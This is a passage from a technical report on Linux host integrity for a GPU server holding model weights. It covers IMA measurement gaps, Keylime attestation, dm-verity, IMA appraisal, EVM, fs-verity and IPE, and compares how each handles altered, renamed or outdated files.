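In the first case, an attacker runs a program from a directory that the verifier ignores. The kernel adds an entry to the list, but the verifier skips it. The attacker then moves the program to a directory that the verifier does check. A move within one filesystem changes the path but not the inode, the kernel's internal record of the file. IMA has already marked that inode as measured, so running the program from its new location adds nothing to the list, and the verifier does not evaluate the program before the next reboot.

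The second case concerns patching. Suppose the node runs a vulnerable program on Monday and the operator updates it on Tuesday. The list then contains an entry for each version, both with the same path. On Wednesday an attacker restores the old version and runs it. Wang found that no third entry appeared, whether or not the restored file had the same inode as the original.

Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that an updated package normally has a new inode, so IMA measures it on first access. Wang agreed but pointed out that this does not help when the old version is restored. IMA keeps a table of the measurements it has recorded and does not append duplicates. The restored file has the same hash and path as Monday's entry, so IMA does not add a new one.

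Zohar said that developers had discussed making the "measured" mark expire after a configurable period, for example by storing a timestamp with it. Nobody had submitted a patch, and she said she would welcome one. Expiry should reveal the moved program, because a new measurement would include the new path. Expiry alone probably would not reveal the restored version, because its new measurement would again duplicate an old entry. A kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` keeps duplicates, which should make the restored version visible but also makes the list longer.

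Until then, the operator can close the first gap by not ignoring directories where programs can run. The practical way to address the second is to reboot after an important security update. Rebooting starts a new, empty list, so the old version would get an entry if anyone ran it again, and the verifier would reject it if the operator had removed its hash from the allowlist.

Wang also asked about scripts, which can escape measurement when a user passes them to an interpreter instead of running them directly.

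### Updates and false alarms

A legitimate update produces the same kind of entry as an attack. Suppose the example node installs a new version of a cryptographic library at 03:00 on Wednesday and restarts a service that uses it. The kernel records a known path with a hash that the allowlist does not contain, and the verifier fails the node at the next quote. An intruder who had replaced the library would have caused the same result. The operator has to look elsewhere to tell them apart:

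| Evidence | Routine update | Malicious replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New entry in the list | Known path, unknown hash | Known path, unknown hash |
| Vendor's package for the new version | Contains a file with this hash | Contains no such file |
| Nodes on the same update schedule | Make the same entry | Usually make no such entry |
| The node's own update record | Shows the installation | May show nothing, though root can edit it |

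Comparing a file with the vendor's package is the best test, because an attacker would have to compromise the vendor or its signing key to fake the package. Agreement between nodes is weaker evidence, because an attacker with access to the whole cluster could change the file on every node.

A false alarm leaves a healthy node unmonitored, because Keylime stops polling any node that fails attestation until the operator restores monitoring. If the operator has also automated the response, the node loses its network connections within seconds, and any job that depends on the node is lost too. Operators who often get false alarms may start ignoring alarms or excluding the files that cause them.

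Ruffin, Wang and colleagues tested such problems in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), a case study of Keylime. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates can make attestation fail on machines that nobody has attacked. The study also identified five weaknesses that an attacker can use to evade IMA-based detection. Dynamically generated policies reduced the problems, but the method still depends on continuous online monitoring.

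Generating policies helps with updates because the new hashes are available as soon as the vendor publishes a package. An operator can turn off automatic updates, hash the new files on a separate machine, add the hashes to the allowlist and only then update the nodes. If the verifier rechecks complete lists, the old hashes have to stay in the allowlist until each node reboots, because the node's list still contains the old entries. A better allowlist can also do without broad exclusions. But no allowlist can help if the kernel didn't record a file's use.

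With file signatures, the verifier doesn't need a list of every file's hash. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 includes signatures in its packages, and Keylime's documentation describes how to use them. The kernel records which signing keys it loads. The verifier compares those keys with a trusted value, then accepts any file with a valid signature from one of them, so an updated library from the vendor passes without changing the policy.

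Signatures have the same disadvantage here as in secure boot, because an older, vulnerable version of a file still has a valid signature. According to Keylime, hashes protect against replacing a file with another signed version or renaming it, but signatures do not. An operator who relies on signatures alone gets fewer false alarms but would accept a downgrade even when the kernel records it.

Signatures also leave some manual work, because unsigned files still need an approved hash or an exclusion. Under Keylime's instructions, the operator adds files and tries again until the node passes. Each exclusion stops an alarm, but excluding a directory that can contain programs also creates the conditions for Wang's first case.

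A signed digest list is a compromise between the two. The vendor signs one list of the hashes of all the files in a package. The node records that it has loaded this list and makes separate entries only for files that are not on it. This shortens the measurement list and makes its contents easier to predict, but the measurement list no longer shows which of the approved files the node used.

### How much to measure

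A broader IMA policy covers more of the files a node uses, but it also produces more entries and more changes to explain. Measuring every file that root reads would cover programs, many configuration files, and files that change daily. If the model server ran as root, the kernel would have to hash the weights before the server could read them. Hashing 1 TB would take more than eight minutes at an assumed 2 GB per second on one processor core. The resulting entries could confirm that the node loaded the intended model, but they would be the same whether or not someone copied it.

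Excluding files by SELinux label is one way to keep such a policy manageable. openSUSE's notes for its Keylime agent package suggest two broad groups of labels, `non_auth_file_type` and `non_security_file_type`, that should cover most of the changing part of a system. These exclusions depend on the labels being correct. If root can give a program the label of a log file, the program can run without an entry in the list under Keylime's demonstration policy.

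Hashing itself should add little overhead on a server that runs the same programs for days, because IMA does most of the hashing when files are first used. Compiling a Linux kernel is a harder case because it starts many programs and reads and writes many files, so *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* uses it as a test.

The length of the list can become the larger problem. The kernel keeps the list in memory, and it never shrinks until the node reboots. At the rate Gedela and Yaswanth measured, reading and hashing 80,000 entries would take about two minutes, a large part of a 300-second interval. A verifier can avoid most of this work by saving the last value it computed and asking only for newer entries, but it has to start from zero whenever the node reboots.

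### Switching kernels without a reboot

After a node switches kernels with kexec, the boot PCRs still reflect the old kernel. The IMA documentation describes policy rules that measure the new kernel's image, initrd and command line. If the node's policy includes these rules, the verifier can use the IMA list to see which kernel the node was preparing to start.

Switching kernels with kexec does not reset PCR 10, so the verifier needs the entries from before and after the switch. The kernel option `CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC` carries the old list over to the new kernel. Without it, the new kernel's list lacks the earlier entries, and the verifier cannot use it to recompute the register's value.

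Even with the option, the copied list can miss entries, according to the documentation. The node copies the list when it loads the new kernel but switches to that kernel later. Any entry that the old kernel makes in between reaches PCR 10 but not the copy, so the replay may fail on a healthy node. The operator can restart the node fully to get a consistent list, or keep programs from starting between the load and the switch.

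### Containers

On a GPU node, the model server often runs in a container, with its Python interpreter and libraries on overlayfs. Keylime's demonstration policy excludes overlayfs because, according to a comment beside the rule, operators almost always want to ignore containers. This avoids large numbers of entries from images that change often, but a matching list may then omit the code that holds the model's weights in memory. The list still covers programs that start from the host's own disk, so it might reveal an intruder who escapes from a container and runs a new tool from that disk.

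If the operator removes the exclusion, the verifier needs approved hashes for every image that the node may run. All containers on a node share one list, and the `ima-ng` format has no field that identifies the container. Two images may have different hashes for `/usr/bin/python3`. The allowlist has to accept both, so an old interpreter approved for one image would also pass in the container that serves the model.

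## Mounting a read-only, verified root filesystem with dm-verity

The IMA measurement list grows with every new file a node uses, and the operator has to account for each entry. An operator who builds the operating system as one fixed image can instead use dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature, to cover every file in the image with a single hash. It presents a disk partition as a read-only device, checks data against that hash as the kernel reads it, and by default refuses to return altered data. Operators usually apply it to the root filesystem, which holds the operating system's own programs, or only to `/usr`, where most of those programs are.

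### How one hash covers two million blocks

Hashing a whole 8 GiB image to check one small read would be far too slow, so dm-verity uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A build tool divides the image into 4 KiB blocks and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single block remains. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a 4 KiB block, and each level is 128 times smaller than the one below:

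```
data              2,097,152 blocks     8 GiB
level 0 hashes       16,384 blocks    64 MiB
level 1 hashes          128 blocks   512 KiB
level 2 hashes            1 block      4 KiB
root hash                             32 bytes
```

The root hash is the hash of the top block. The tree has 16,513 blocks, about 64.5 MiB, and adds 0.8% to the size of the image.

When the kernel reads a data block from the disk, it works up the tree. The salt is a fixed value that the build tool mixes into every hash:

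```
H(salt || data block)      must match its entry in level 0
H(salt || level 0 block)   must match its entry in level 1
H(salt || level 1 block)   must match its entry in level 2
H(salt || level 2 block)   must equal the root hash
```

One read therefore needs at most four hashes, and usually fewer, because the kernel keeps recently checked hash blocks in memory.

An attacker who changes a data block on the disk can recompute the three hash blocks above it almost instantly. The new tree is consistent but has a different root hash, so all the protection depends on the kernel having the right one. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that "there is no other authenticity beyond this point".

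Sources differ on when dm-verity checks data. Bottlerocket's *Restricted Filesystem*, a page about Amazon's operating system for running containers, describes a comparison after every write. The Linux kernel documentation describes a check when the disk is accessed, on a read-only device. AWS's *Security features of Bottlerocket, an open source Linux-based operating system* includes a demonstration consistent with the kernel documentation, in which a node with an overwritten hash tree rebooted once the kernel had to read from the disk again. An assessor should therefore expect no alarm from an altered block that the kernel does not read.

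### Getting the root hash to the kernel

Bottlerocket stores the root hash in the configuration file of its bootloader, GRUB. According to Bottlerocket's *Chain of Trust*, the firmware first verifies shim, a small program that starts GRUB. GRUB then verifies the signature on its configuration file and calls shim to verify the kernel. A failure at any step stops the boot.

Other systems use a unified kernel image (UKI), a single signed file that contains the kernel, the initrd and the kernel command line (the settings the kernel receives at start-up). *Boot chain and integrity guarantees*, from the security-hardened Linux system CLIP OS, describes a command line that includes the root hash, so the same signature protects it too. Garden Linux's *Secure Boot* describes a variant that puts the entire root filesystem inside the signed file and needs no separate root hash.

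The kernel can also check a signature on the root hash, using keys it already trusts. The signature identifies who approved an image, but the verifier needs a measurement to tell which approved image the node is using.

Suppose the firmware on the example node hashes the UKI into a PCR at 09:00 on Monday. That one measurement covers the root hash, and through it all 2,097,152 data blocks, although the node didn't hash the full 8 GiB during start-up. It also covers the initrd, which has to set up dm-verity with the right root hash. The vendor can build one initrd for all nodes, so the operator no longer needs a separate reference value for each machine.

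The same measurement still limits what the node can read from the image on Thursday. If the kernel is still intact, any block it loads from the image must match Monday's root hash. Boot measurements of an ordinary, writable system disk don't limit later reads in this way.

### Building, updating and rolling back an image

1. **Build.** On a separate machine, the operator assembles the operating system, GPU driver and container software into an image, then generates its hash tree and root hash. Files that have to change go on another partition.
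2. **Sign.** The operator puts the root hash on the command line, signs the UKI and gives the verifier the expected boot measurements.
3. **Boot.** The firmware checks and measures the UKI. The initrd sets up dm-verity and mounts the image read-only. The verifier checks a quote before it releases the key to the weights.
4. **Update.** The node writes the next image to an inactive partition. The operator adds the new reference values, moves jobs off the node, and reboots it into the new image.
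5. **Roll back.** If the new image fails, the node boots the previous one, which is still on the other partition.

Bottlerocket's *Updates* describes swapping whole images this way instead of updating individual packages. Flatcar, another Linux system for containers, has two interchangeable `/usr` partitions. The bootloader chooses between them using flags that record each partition's boot priority, its remaining boot attempts and whether it has booted successfully.

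Rollback can also reintroduce old flaws, because Secure Boot still accepts the previous image, just as it accepts an old bootloader. If the verifier keeps the old reference values, an attacker can downgrade the node unnoticed, but dropping them immediately causes a node that rolls back for a harmless reason to fail attestation. A sensible compromise is to accept the old image for a short, fixed period, and to drop its reference values at once when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are using.

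Relying on image updates can also delay security patches. Microsoft's *Azure Container Linux overview*, which describes an operating system for the company's managed Kubernetes service, lists weekly images and no support for the service's separate security patch channel. With a flaw like Copy Fail, waiting for the next weekly image could leave a node exposed to a public exploit for days.

### Choosing a response to a bad block

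By default, the kernel returns an error to the program that asked for the block. The operator can choose a different response:

| Setting | What the kernel does | Consequence for a server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Refuses the read | The node keeps running, though the affected program may fail |
| `ignore_corruption` | Logs the problem and returns the data anyway | The altered code can run |
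| `restart_on_corruption` | Restarts the node | Clears memory, including evidence of an intrusion |
| `panic_on_corruption` | Stops with a kernel panic | Ends all jobs, but may allow a memory dump if the operator has set one up |

Restarting does not repair the disk, so a node can fail the same check repeatedly. According to the Linux kernel documentation, other software must therefore prevent restart loops. AWS warns that a corrupted Bottlerocket node may reboot several times before the cloud service replaces it.

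A failed check does not show whether the cause is an attack or a failing drive. With optional forward error correction, the kernel can use extra stored data to rebuild damaged blocks, and it checks the rebuilt data against the hash tree too.

Another option, `check_at_most_once`, verifies each data block only the first time the kernel reads it. This detects changes made while the node was off, but it can miss changes to a block after its first check, for example if the disk later returns different data. The option is meant for systems with little memory or processing power, so there is little reason to accept that risk on an eight-GPU server.

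### Current server systems

Google's Container-Optimized OS has a read-only root filesystem. Google Cloud's *Security Overview* says that the kernel verifies this filesystem on each boot and does not boot if there is an error. Google Cloud names dm-verity as the integrity check. Microsoft has two systems with a verified `/usr`, Azure Linux with OS Guard and Azure Container Linux. The first, covered in Microsoft's *OS Guard overview*, is a preview that the second is replacing.

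| System | Verified part | Protection at boot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottlerocket | Root filesystem | Secure Boot by default in newer variants, if the firmware supports it |
| Flatcar | `/usr` | Depends on where it runs |
| Container-Optimized OS | Root filesystem | Kernel refuses to boot after a failed check |
| Azure Linux with OS Guard | `/usr` and container layers | Secure Boot and a UKI measured in a virtual TPM |
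| Azure Container Linux | `/usr` | Secure Boot and a UKI measured in a virtual TPM |

A verified filesystem is of limited use to a remote verifier unless the boot measurements cover its root hash. In early 2025, Flatcar's *Supply chain security mechanisms* listed a full chain of trust through the TPM as future work. Azure Container Linux is based on Flatcar and adds the measured UKI. It also supports NVIDIA GPU nodes with x86-64 processors, so it is the closer match to the example node of Microsoft's two systems.

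dm-verity does not stop anyone from running a program stored elsewhere. OS Guard adds Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a kernel feature that can restrict execution to files from trusted, signed volumes, including container layers. In the preview, however, IPE only logs violations, and so does the access-control system SELinux. Azure Container Linux enforces SELinux but does not yet include IPE. A later version of Microsoft's *Azure Container Linux overview* sets 10 December 2026 as the end of support for OS Guard and 10 March 2027 as the date when Microsoft removes its images. An assessor should therefore check whether IPE is present and blocking on the actual node, rather than rely on the product's feature list.

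### What stays writable or unverified

A server needs somewhere to put logs, settings, container images and models. All of these are usually outside the verified image:

| Place | After a reboot | What an intruder could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/var` and home directories | Remain | Programs, login keys and saved settings |
| tmpfs, including `/etc` on Bottlerocket and Container-Optimized OS | Starts afresh | Settings and programs, until the next reboot |
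| A writable overlay on top of verified files | Disappears if it is in memory, remains if it is on disk | Replacements for programs in the image |
| Container images | Remain | The model server and its libraries |
| Local model storage | Remains | The model's weights |
| Host and GPU memory | Clears | Running code, kernel data and loaded weights |

Mount settings can block direct execution from some of these places. On Container-Optimized OS, programs cannot start from `/tmp` or most of `/var`, but they can start from `/etc` and from Docker's storage under `/var`.

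Overlays need care because a program sees the replacement file instead of the verified one below it. *Read-Only Roots*, an older Microsoft document, discusses in-memory overlays, which let programs change files while the node runs but lose those changes when it restarts. The underlying dm-verity device would still report no corruption after such a change.

The operator can extend verification to container images. OS Guard uses signed dm-verity hashes for container layers. If the filesystem supports fs-verity, the container runtime containerd can use it to protect individual files rather than a whole device.

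The weights could have their own dm-verity volume. A hash tree for 1 TB would take about 7.9 GB, again 0.8%, and the kernel would check the weights block by block as the model server loads them. This spreads the hashing over the load, whereas IMA would have to finish it before the first read. dm-verity would stop the node from loading altered weights from the disk, but any program with permission to read the weights could still copy them. ArchWiki, the manual of the Arch Linux community, warns that the root user can easily turn off dm-verity on a partition other than the root filesystem.

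### Recognising a faulty or bypassed set-up

A product described as "immutable" may not be using dm-verity. A filesystem can be read-only without verification, and CentOS notes that on one such design, root can make `/usr` writable again with a single command. A Flatcar training page shows how to trace `/usr` to its underlying device and confirm that it uses dm-verity.

| Observation | Possible explanation |
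| --- | --- |
| `/usr` is on an ordinary partition | The operator never enabled verification, or someone bypassed it |
| dm-verity reports C, for corruption | At least one check has failed |
| dm-verity reports V, for valid, but an unknown overlay covers `/usr` | Programs are using files from outside the verified image |
| The node restarts repeatedly | The disk is damaged or someone has altered it |
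| Boot measurements differ without a planned update | The node booted another image, command line or kernel |

A V status means only that every check so far has passed. It does not cover blocks the kernel has not read, and an attacker who controls the kernel can report V regardless. An overlay on `/usr` can be legitimate, because Flatcar and Azure Container Linux use system extensions to add host software.

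If the boot chain does not protect the root hash, a complete replacement image can pass verification. ArchWiki describes how an attacker could replace an unsigned kernel image together with the root hash inside it. The node would then verify the attacker's filesystem and report V. Secure Boot would reject the unsigned replacement, and a verifier would detect that its measurement had changed. An early version of Bottlerocket's *Security Features* described this weakness and called Bottlerocket's protection "incomplete" against an attacker with full access to the disk. Bottlerocket has since added Secure Boot, but some older types of AWS virtual machine cannot use it.

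### Persistence on disk and persistence in memory

Suppose an intruder gains root on the example node and tries to replace a system program with a backdoored version. On an ordinary disk, the backdoor would start again after every reboot. With dm-verity, the kernel rejects the write to the mounted filesystem, and a change made directly to the disk fails the check at the next read. The read-only root filesystem also blocks some container escapes, such as CVE-2019-5736, which allowed a container to overwrite the host program that starts containers.

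The intruder can still try to persist elsewhere. Bottlerocket saves its settings across reboots and uses them to rebuild configuration files each time it starts. AWS warns that anyone with write access to the settings interface can run a host container from any source, with powers that bypass other restrictions. SELinux denies ordinary containers this access, so an operator should avoid giving containers privileges that would allow it.

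The main gain for the verifier is a shorter allowlist. One set of boot measurements can replace thousands of file hashes, and the operator knows the new values before an update starts. The operator can then limit IMA to programs outside the image, but IMA will no longer record which system programs the node used. A fixed image also prevents Wang's second case for the files it contains, because an attacker cannot restore one old program without changing the image. Restoring a complete old image requires a reboot and produces different boot measurements.

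A read-only root filesystem verified by dm-verity does not stop an exploit in memory, such as Bad Epoll. Copy Fail alters the cached copy of a file after dm-verity has checked it, so even a program from the verified image can run with changed contents.

Microsoft's *Azure Linux with OS Guard on AKS*, a training exercise, states that dm-verity and IPE depend on a trustworthy kernel. It says Trusted Launch, Azure's combination of Secure Boot and a virtual TPM, ensures that the kernel is trustworthy. But Trusted Launch checks the kernel only before it runs.

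Regular reboots work better with a verified image, because they clear memory and then load known system files. AWS recommends replacing hosts periodically to disrupt an attacker who has compromised the kernel. But replacing hosts would rarely prevent theft, because an intruder could copy the weights within minutes.

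## Blocking altered files with IMA appraisal, EVM and fs-verity

A verified root image does not cover the node's writable storage or drivers the operator installs separately. The operator needs to replace these files one at a time, so a single hash over the whole partition is impractical. Linux can instead check individual files and refuse to use those that fail.

IMA appraisal blocks access to altered files, and it needs neither a TPM nor a remote verifier. Three other kernel features work alongside it. The Extended Verification Module (EVM) protects file metadata, fs-verity lets the kernel check large files efficiently, and Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) allows or blocks code according to where it came from.

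### Hashes and signatures in security.ima

IMA stores either the expected hash of each file's contents or a signature in `security.ima`, an extended attribute (a small field that the filesystem keeps with the file). When a program uses a file that an appraisal rule covers, the kernel hashes the file and compares the result with the attribute. If they don't match, the program gets a "Permission denied" error.

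Hashes suit files that change, such as configuration files, because the kernel updates the stored hash after a permitted write, when the last process writing to the file closes it, according to the IMA documentation. But an intruder with root can also overwrite a program, and the kernel will store the new hash. The openSUSE set-up guide *SDB:Ima evm* states that plain hashes provide no real security on their own.

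Signatures suit files that should never change. The operator or vendor signs the file on another machine, and the node has only the public key. Root can still alter the file but cannot produce a new signature for it. These rules require signatures on programs, shared libraries and kernel modules:

```
appraise func=BPRM_CHECK appraise_type=imasig
appraise func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC appraise_type=imasig
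appraise func=MODULE_CHECK appraise_type=imasig
```

Without `appraise_type`, the kernel would also accept a plain hash.

The public keys are in a kernel keyring called `.ima`. Root cannot add arbitrary keys, because the kernel accepts a certificate only if a key it already trusts has signed it. A second keyring, `.blacklist`, contains revoked keys and the hashes of banned files. According to the Linux kernel documentation, all appraisal now checks this keyring by default.

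A kernel setting, `ima_appraise`, controls what happens to a file that fails:

| Mode | Response to a failed check |
| --- | --- |
| `enforce` (default) | Refuses access |
| `log` | Allows access and records the failure |
| `fix` | Stores a new hash, unless the file has a signature |
| `off` | Does not check files |

A node in enforce mode blocks nothing unless its policy contains appraisal rules. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* gives the built-in policy `appraise_tcb` as the typical starting point. That policy covers only files that root owns. If an attacker hijacks a model server and uses its ordinary account to download a program, that account owns the file, so the policy does not cover it.

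### Why EVM's keyed hash misses changes by root

An intruder can also change a file's metadata without changing its contents. For example, setting the set-user-ID bit on an approved program that root owns makes the program run with root's rights. Its IMA signature remains valid because the signature covers only the contents.

EVM stores a second value, `security.evm`, which covers the metadata. One form is an HMAC, a hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key:

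```
security.evm = HMAC(key, security.ima, SELinux label, capabilities,
                    owner, group, permissions, inode number, ...)
```

Since `security.ima` is one of the inputs, the HMAC indirectly protects the contents too. The kernel has the key while the node is running and recalculates the HMAC after each permitted change. The result therefore depends on how someone altered the file:

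| | Root edits a program on the running node | A thief edits it on a removed disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash in `security.ima` | The kernel updates it | The thief can update it |
| HMAC in `security.evm` | The kernel updates it | The thief has no key, so the old value stays |
| Next use of the program | Runs | Kernel refuses access |

A valid HMAC is therefore evidence against offline tampering only.

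Even this depends on how the node protects the key. openSUSE describes a key that never leaves the TPM and is available only after a trusted boot. In the weaker arrangement in the IMA documentation, the TPM decrypts a master key, typically without first requiring a password or particular PCR values, and the kernel uses the master key to decrypt the HMAC key. Someone who starts the node from another disk might therefore be able to recover the HMAC key and forge HMACs. Tying the master key to the boot PCRs should prevent this. Some operators may give every node the same HMAC key so that they can label an image once, but then one compromised node exposes the key for all.

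The other form of `security.evm` is a signature made with a private key that is not on the node. If root changes the file's contents or permissions, the signature no longer verifies, and the kernel cannot replace it. This solves the problem for files that should stay the same. A portable signature leaves out the inode number and another value specific to one installation, so a vendor can ship it in a package. It can also replace the IMA signature, because IMA accepts an EVM signature on a file that has no IMA signature, as Zohar explained on the kernel mailing list in 2026.

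EVM is off when the kernel starts. The Linux kernel documentation (2011) on EVM's control file recommends loading the keys and enabling EVM as early as possible, normally from the initrd. The operator can enable only signature checking and then lock the setting until the next reboot.

### fs-verity for model weights

Hashing all the weights with IMA before each load would delay the model server's start by minutes. fs-verity avoids most of this delay by building a hash tree for a single file, much as dm-verity does for a partition, and then making the file's contents read-only. According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel can then return the file's digest in constant time, regardless of file size.

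Suppose the example node stores its weights as eight 125 GB files. It builds the hash trees once, after downloading the files. Each time the model server restarts, IMA can check the eight digests against their signatures almost immediately. The kernel verifies each block of data when reading it from the disk, so it also detects a disk that returns different data later. An altered block causes a read error or, if the program has mapped the file into memory, a signal that normally ends the program.

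fs-verity alone does not check whether a file's digest is the right one. Root can delete a protected file and put an ordinary file in its place, as a reader pointed out in a comment on LWN's *A possible step toward integrity measurement for Fedora* (2021). An IMA rule that requires a signed fs-verity digest would reject the replacement. IMA rules cannot name paths, so the operator could put the weights on a separate filesystem and write a rule for it.

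fs-verity also has built-in signatures, but the kernel documentation urges great care with them. Turning them on does not force any file to use fs-verity, and root can add certificates to their keyring unless the operator has closed it.

Copies and restored backups of a protected file also lack the protection, so the node has to enable fs-verity again each time it fetches the weights. A model server that normally bypasses the page cache will have to read these files through the cache.

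### Allowing code by origin with IPE

Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes rules based on a file's origin, such as whether it is on a dm-verity volume with a signed root hash. A policy for the example node might look like this:

```
policy_name=GPU_Node policy_version=1.0.0
DEFAULT action=DENY
op=EXECUTE  dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=KMODULE  dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
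op=FIRMWARE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

If an intruder saves a new program under `/var`, no ALLOW rule matches, so the kernel refuses to run it. The last two lines allow kernel modules and device firmware from verified volumes. Without them, the default would block the GPU driver's kernel module. Other rules can allow individual files that use fs-verity.

The operator signs the policy, and the kernel does not replace it with an older version. But the kernel does not keep the version number across reboots, so the node should load its current policy promptly each time it starts. Otherwise an intruder could load an old, signed policy first.

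The developer page *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* in the Linux kernel documentation explains why IPE's developers built it around dm-verity instead of IMA and EVM. They wanted to protect some data files as well as programs, and used SELinux labels to select those files. With IMA and EVM, an attacker with access to the disk could erase both the labels and the EVM values, and the kernel could no longer identify which files to check. With dm-verity, the labels are part of the verified volume, so erasing them makes the check fail.

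IPE can also block unsigned BPF programs, a possible source of rootkits, if the kernel includes a companion feature called Hornet that checks their signatures. IPE cannot verify code that a program generates in memory, so a policy that denies by default can break legitimate software that runs such code.

### A driver library and three substitutions

Suppose the operator installs version 2 of a GPU driver library outside the root image and signs both its contents and its metadata. The node is in enforce mode with the three rules shown earlier. Version 1, which the operator signed last year, has a known flaw. An intruder with root tries three changes:

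- **An altered library.** The intruder replaces version 2 with a copy that contains extra code.
- **A renamed program.** The intruder puts a different approved program where the node expects its security monitor.
- **An outdated library.** The intruder restores version 1 with its original signature.

| Protection | Altered library | Renamed program | Outdated library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMA hash, with or without an EVM HMAC | Loads | Runs | Loads |
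| IMA signature, with or without an EVM signature | Blocked | Runs | Loads, unless its hash or key is on `.blacklist` |
| fs-verity alone | Loads | Runs | Loads |
| IPE, with all code on signed dm-verity volumes | Blocked | Blocked if copied elsewhere | Blocked as a single file, but an old signed volume passes |

fs-verity alone stops none of the three. An EVM signature adds nothing here because the intruder has not changed any metadata that it covers.

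A renamed program is the hardest case to block. The IMA documentation states that appraisal does not cover file names, because a name belongs to the directory, not the file. In its example, `mv` still passes appraisal after someone renames it `rm`. With IPE and dm-verity, nobody can rename a file inside the read-only volume, but root might still mount one verified file over the path of another.

IMA measures file names, so a verifier can detect an approved program in the wrong place, and the verifier's allowlist can exclude version 1. But because of the two gaps that Wang reported, moving a program or restoring a library may add no entry to IMA's measurement list. Copying the program to the monitor's path normally does add one.

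Blocking the outdated library locally needs extra work. The operator can ban its hash, or revoke the signing key and re-sign every current file. With IPE, the operator can deny an old volume's root hash in a rule placed above the one that allows all signed volumes.

### The case against signing every distribution file

In *IMA gadgets*, Weimer (2021) of Red Hat argued that signing every file in a Linux distribution adds little beyond the hashes already in its packages. The signatures at the time did not cover file permissions or names, so an attacker could make any signed program run as root, or move a harmless signed file to a place where the system would treat it as instructions. Because a distribution contains so many files, he expected many to be useful to an attacker.

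The template hash belongs to the measurement list, which a verifier checks. The kernel does not use it to decide whether to open a file. Taylor (2021), who said he was new to IMA, did not account for this when he replied that moving a file should cause a failure because the template hash includes its path.

Chikunov (2021) forwarded the post to the IMA developers and called the lack of name protection a major problem. Zohar replied that EVM is meant to protect metadata and that signatures, unlike hashes, show where a file came from. She acknowledged that names were a known gap. Developers had tried hashing directories, but the work covered only one directory level, and they later removed the experimental code. Chikunov suggested adding the name and the directory's inode number to the EVM signature, but noted that a vendor cannot know the inode number in advance.

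Signatures also have two advantages over package hashes. Another reader of LWN's *A possible step toward integrity measurement for Fedora* noted that the package manager checks its hashes only on request, and that an attacker can edit the database that contains them. IMA instead checks files when programs use them, and the signing key can stay off the node.

These replies answer Weimer's comparison with hashes and, if the operator uses EVM, his point about permissions, but not his point about names. Segitz (2021) of SUSE agreed that signatures do little for security on a normal Linux system, but thought a stripped-down one could be different. Finkenauer (2021) gave "locked-down vendor systems" as a suitable use and described a set-up with signed programs on a read-only filesystem, writable data on a filesystem from which programs cannot run, and restricted interpreters.

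A GPU node that only serves one model can come close to this. The operator can sign the few hundred files the node needs with a dedicated key. An intruder then has far fewer approved files to misuse than if the key covered a whole distribution.

### How a verifier learns that blocking was on

When a node blocks the altered library, it returns an error and may also record the event in its own audit log. A remote verifier sees neither in a quote. If a measurement rule also covers the library, the library's hash appears in the IMA measurement list, because the kernel measures a file before appraising it. But the entry has no field for the outcome, so it looks the same whether the kernel blocked the library or loaded it. The `ima-sig` format adds the file's signature, which lets the verifier check who signed the file.

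To conclude that the node blocked the file, the verifier has to establish how the node was configured:

| Question | Evidence | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was IMA in enforce mode? | Boot measurements of the kernel command line and Secure Boot state | An attacker in the kernel can change the mode in memory |
| Which appraisal rules applied? | The boot measurements for a built-in policy, or an IMA entry for a policy file | Root may be able to load another policy unless the node requires signed ones |
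| Which keys did the kernel trust? | IMA entries for keys added to keyrings | Needs a measurement rule for keys |
| Was EVM on? | Boot measurement of an initrd that enables it | Enabling it may have failed |
| Was IPE enforcing? | Boot measurements, plus audit records of later changes | Root may be able to turn enforcement off while the node runs |

*Allow ima_appraise bootparam to be set when SB is enabled* (Snowberg, 2022), a proposed kernel change, states that a kernel started with Secure Boot ignores every `ima_appraise` mode except enforce. According to openSUSE, only a reboot can turn off an active IMA policy. Boot measurements can therefore support a claim about appraisal days later, provided that the kernel is intact and nobody could have loaded a weaker policy.

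IPE has a file that switches it between enforcing and only logging. If SELinux or a similar system is on, writing to this file requires a specific administrative privilege, which root normally has. The kernel records the switch in the audit log, so the operator should continuously send that log to another machine. An SELinux policy could also deny the privilege to every program except a trusted set-up program.

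### Roll-out mistakes

Red Hat describes two steps for turning on appraisal with hashes. The operator starts the node in fix mode and reads every file the policy covers, then reboots in enforce mode. If an intruder has already altered a program, fix mode stores the altered version's hash as the correct one. Fix mode also requires turning Secure Boot off, and the operator may forget to turn it back on. A node left in fix or log mode runs normally and blocks nothing, so the fault is easy to miss. Trying to run an unsigned test program on each new node would reveal it.

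Missing signatures cause the opposite problem. According to the kernel documentation, vendors sign most packages but usually not the files inside them. If a GPU driver's files are unsigned, enforce mode will block them until the operator signs them. Fedora's *Signed RPM Contents*, a plan to add file signatures to that Linux distribution, did not include a default policy, and the signatures are written to disk only if the operator installs a plugin. In Fedora's *F37* ticket, a user reported that newly installed packages seemed to have no IMA attributes even with the plugin.

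Signing too much can also lock users out. Xu (2025) found that Fedora's signatures failed on files that change after installation, including the list of user groups and the settings for remote login. Fix mode did not help because it does not change signed files. Xu changed the signing script to remove `security.ima` from files that fail verification. This is reasonable on a new installation, but running the script after a compromise could remove the evidence that someone had altered a file.

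A mistake in the initrd can prevent the node from starting. openSUSE suggests keeping a spare initrd without IMA for this case. An intruder could boot the spare too, so its measurement should not be on the verifier's normal list of accepted values.

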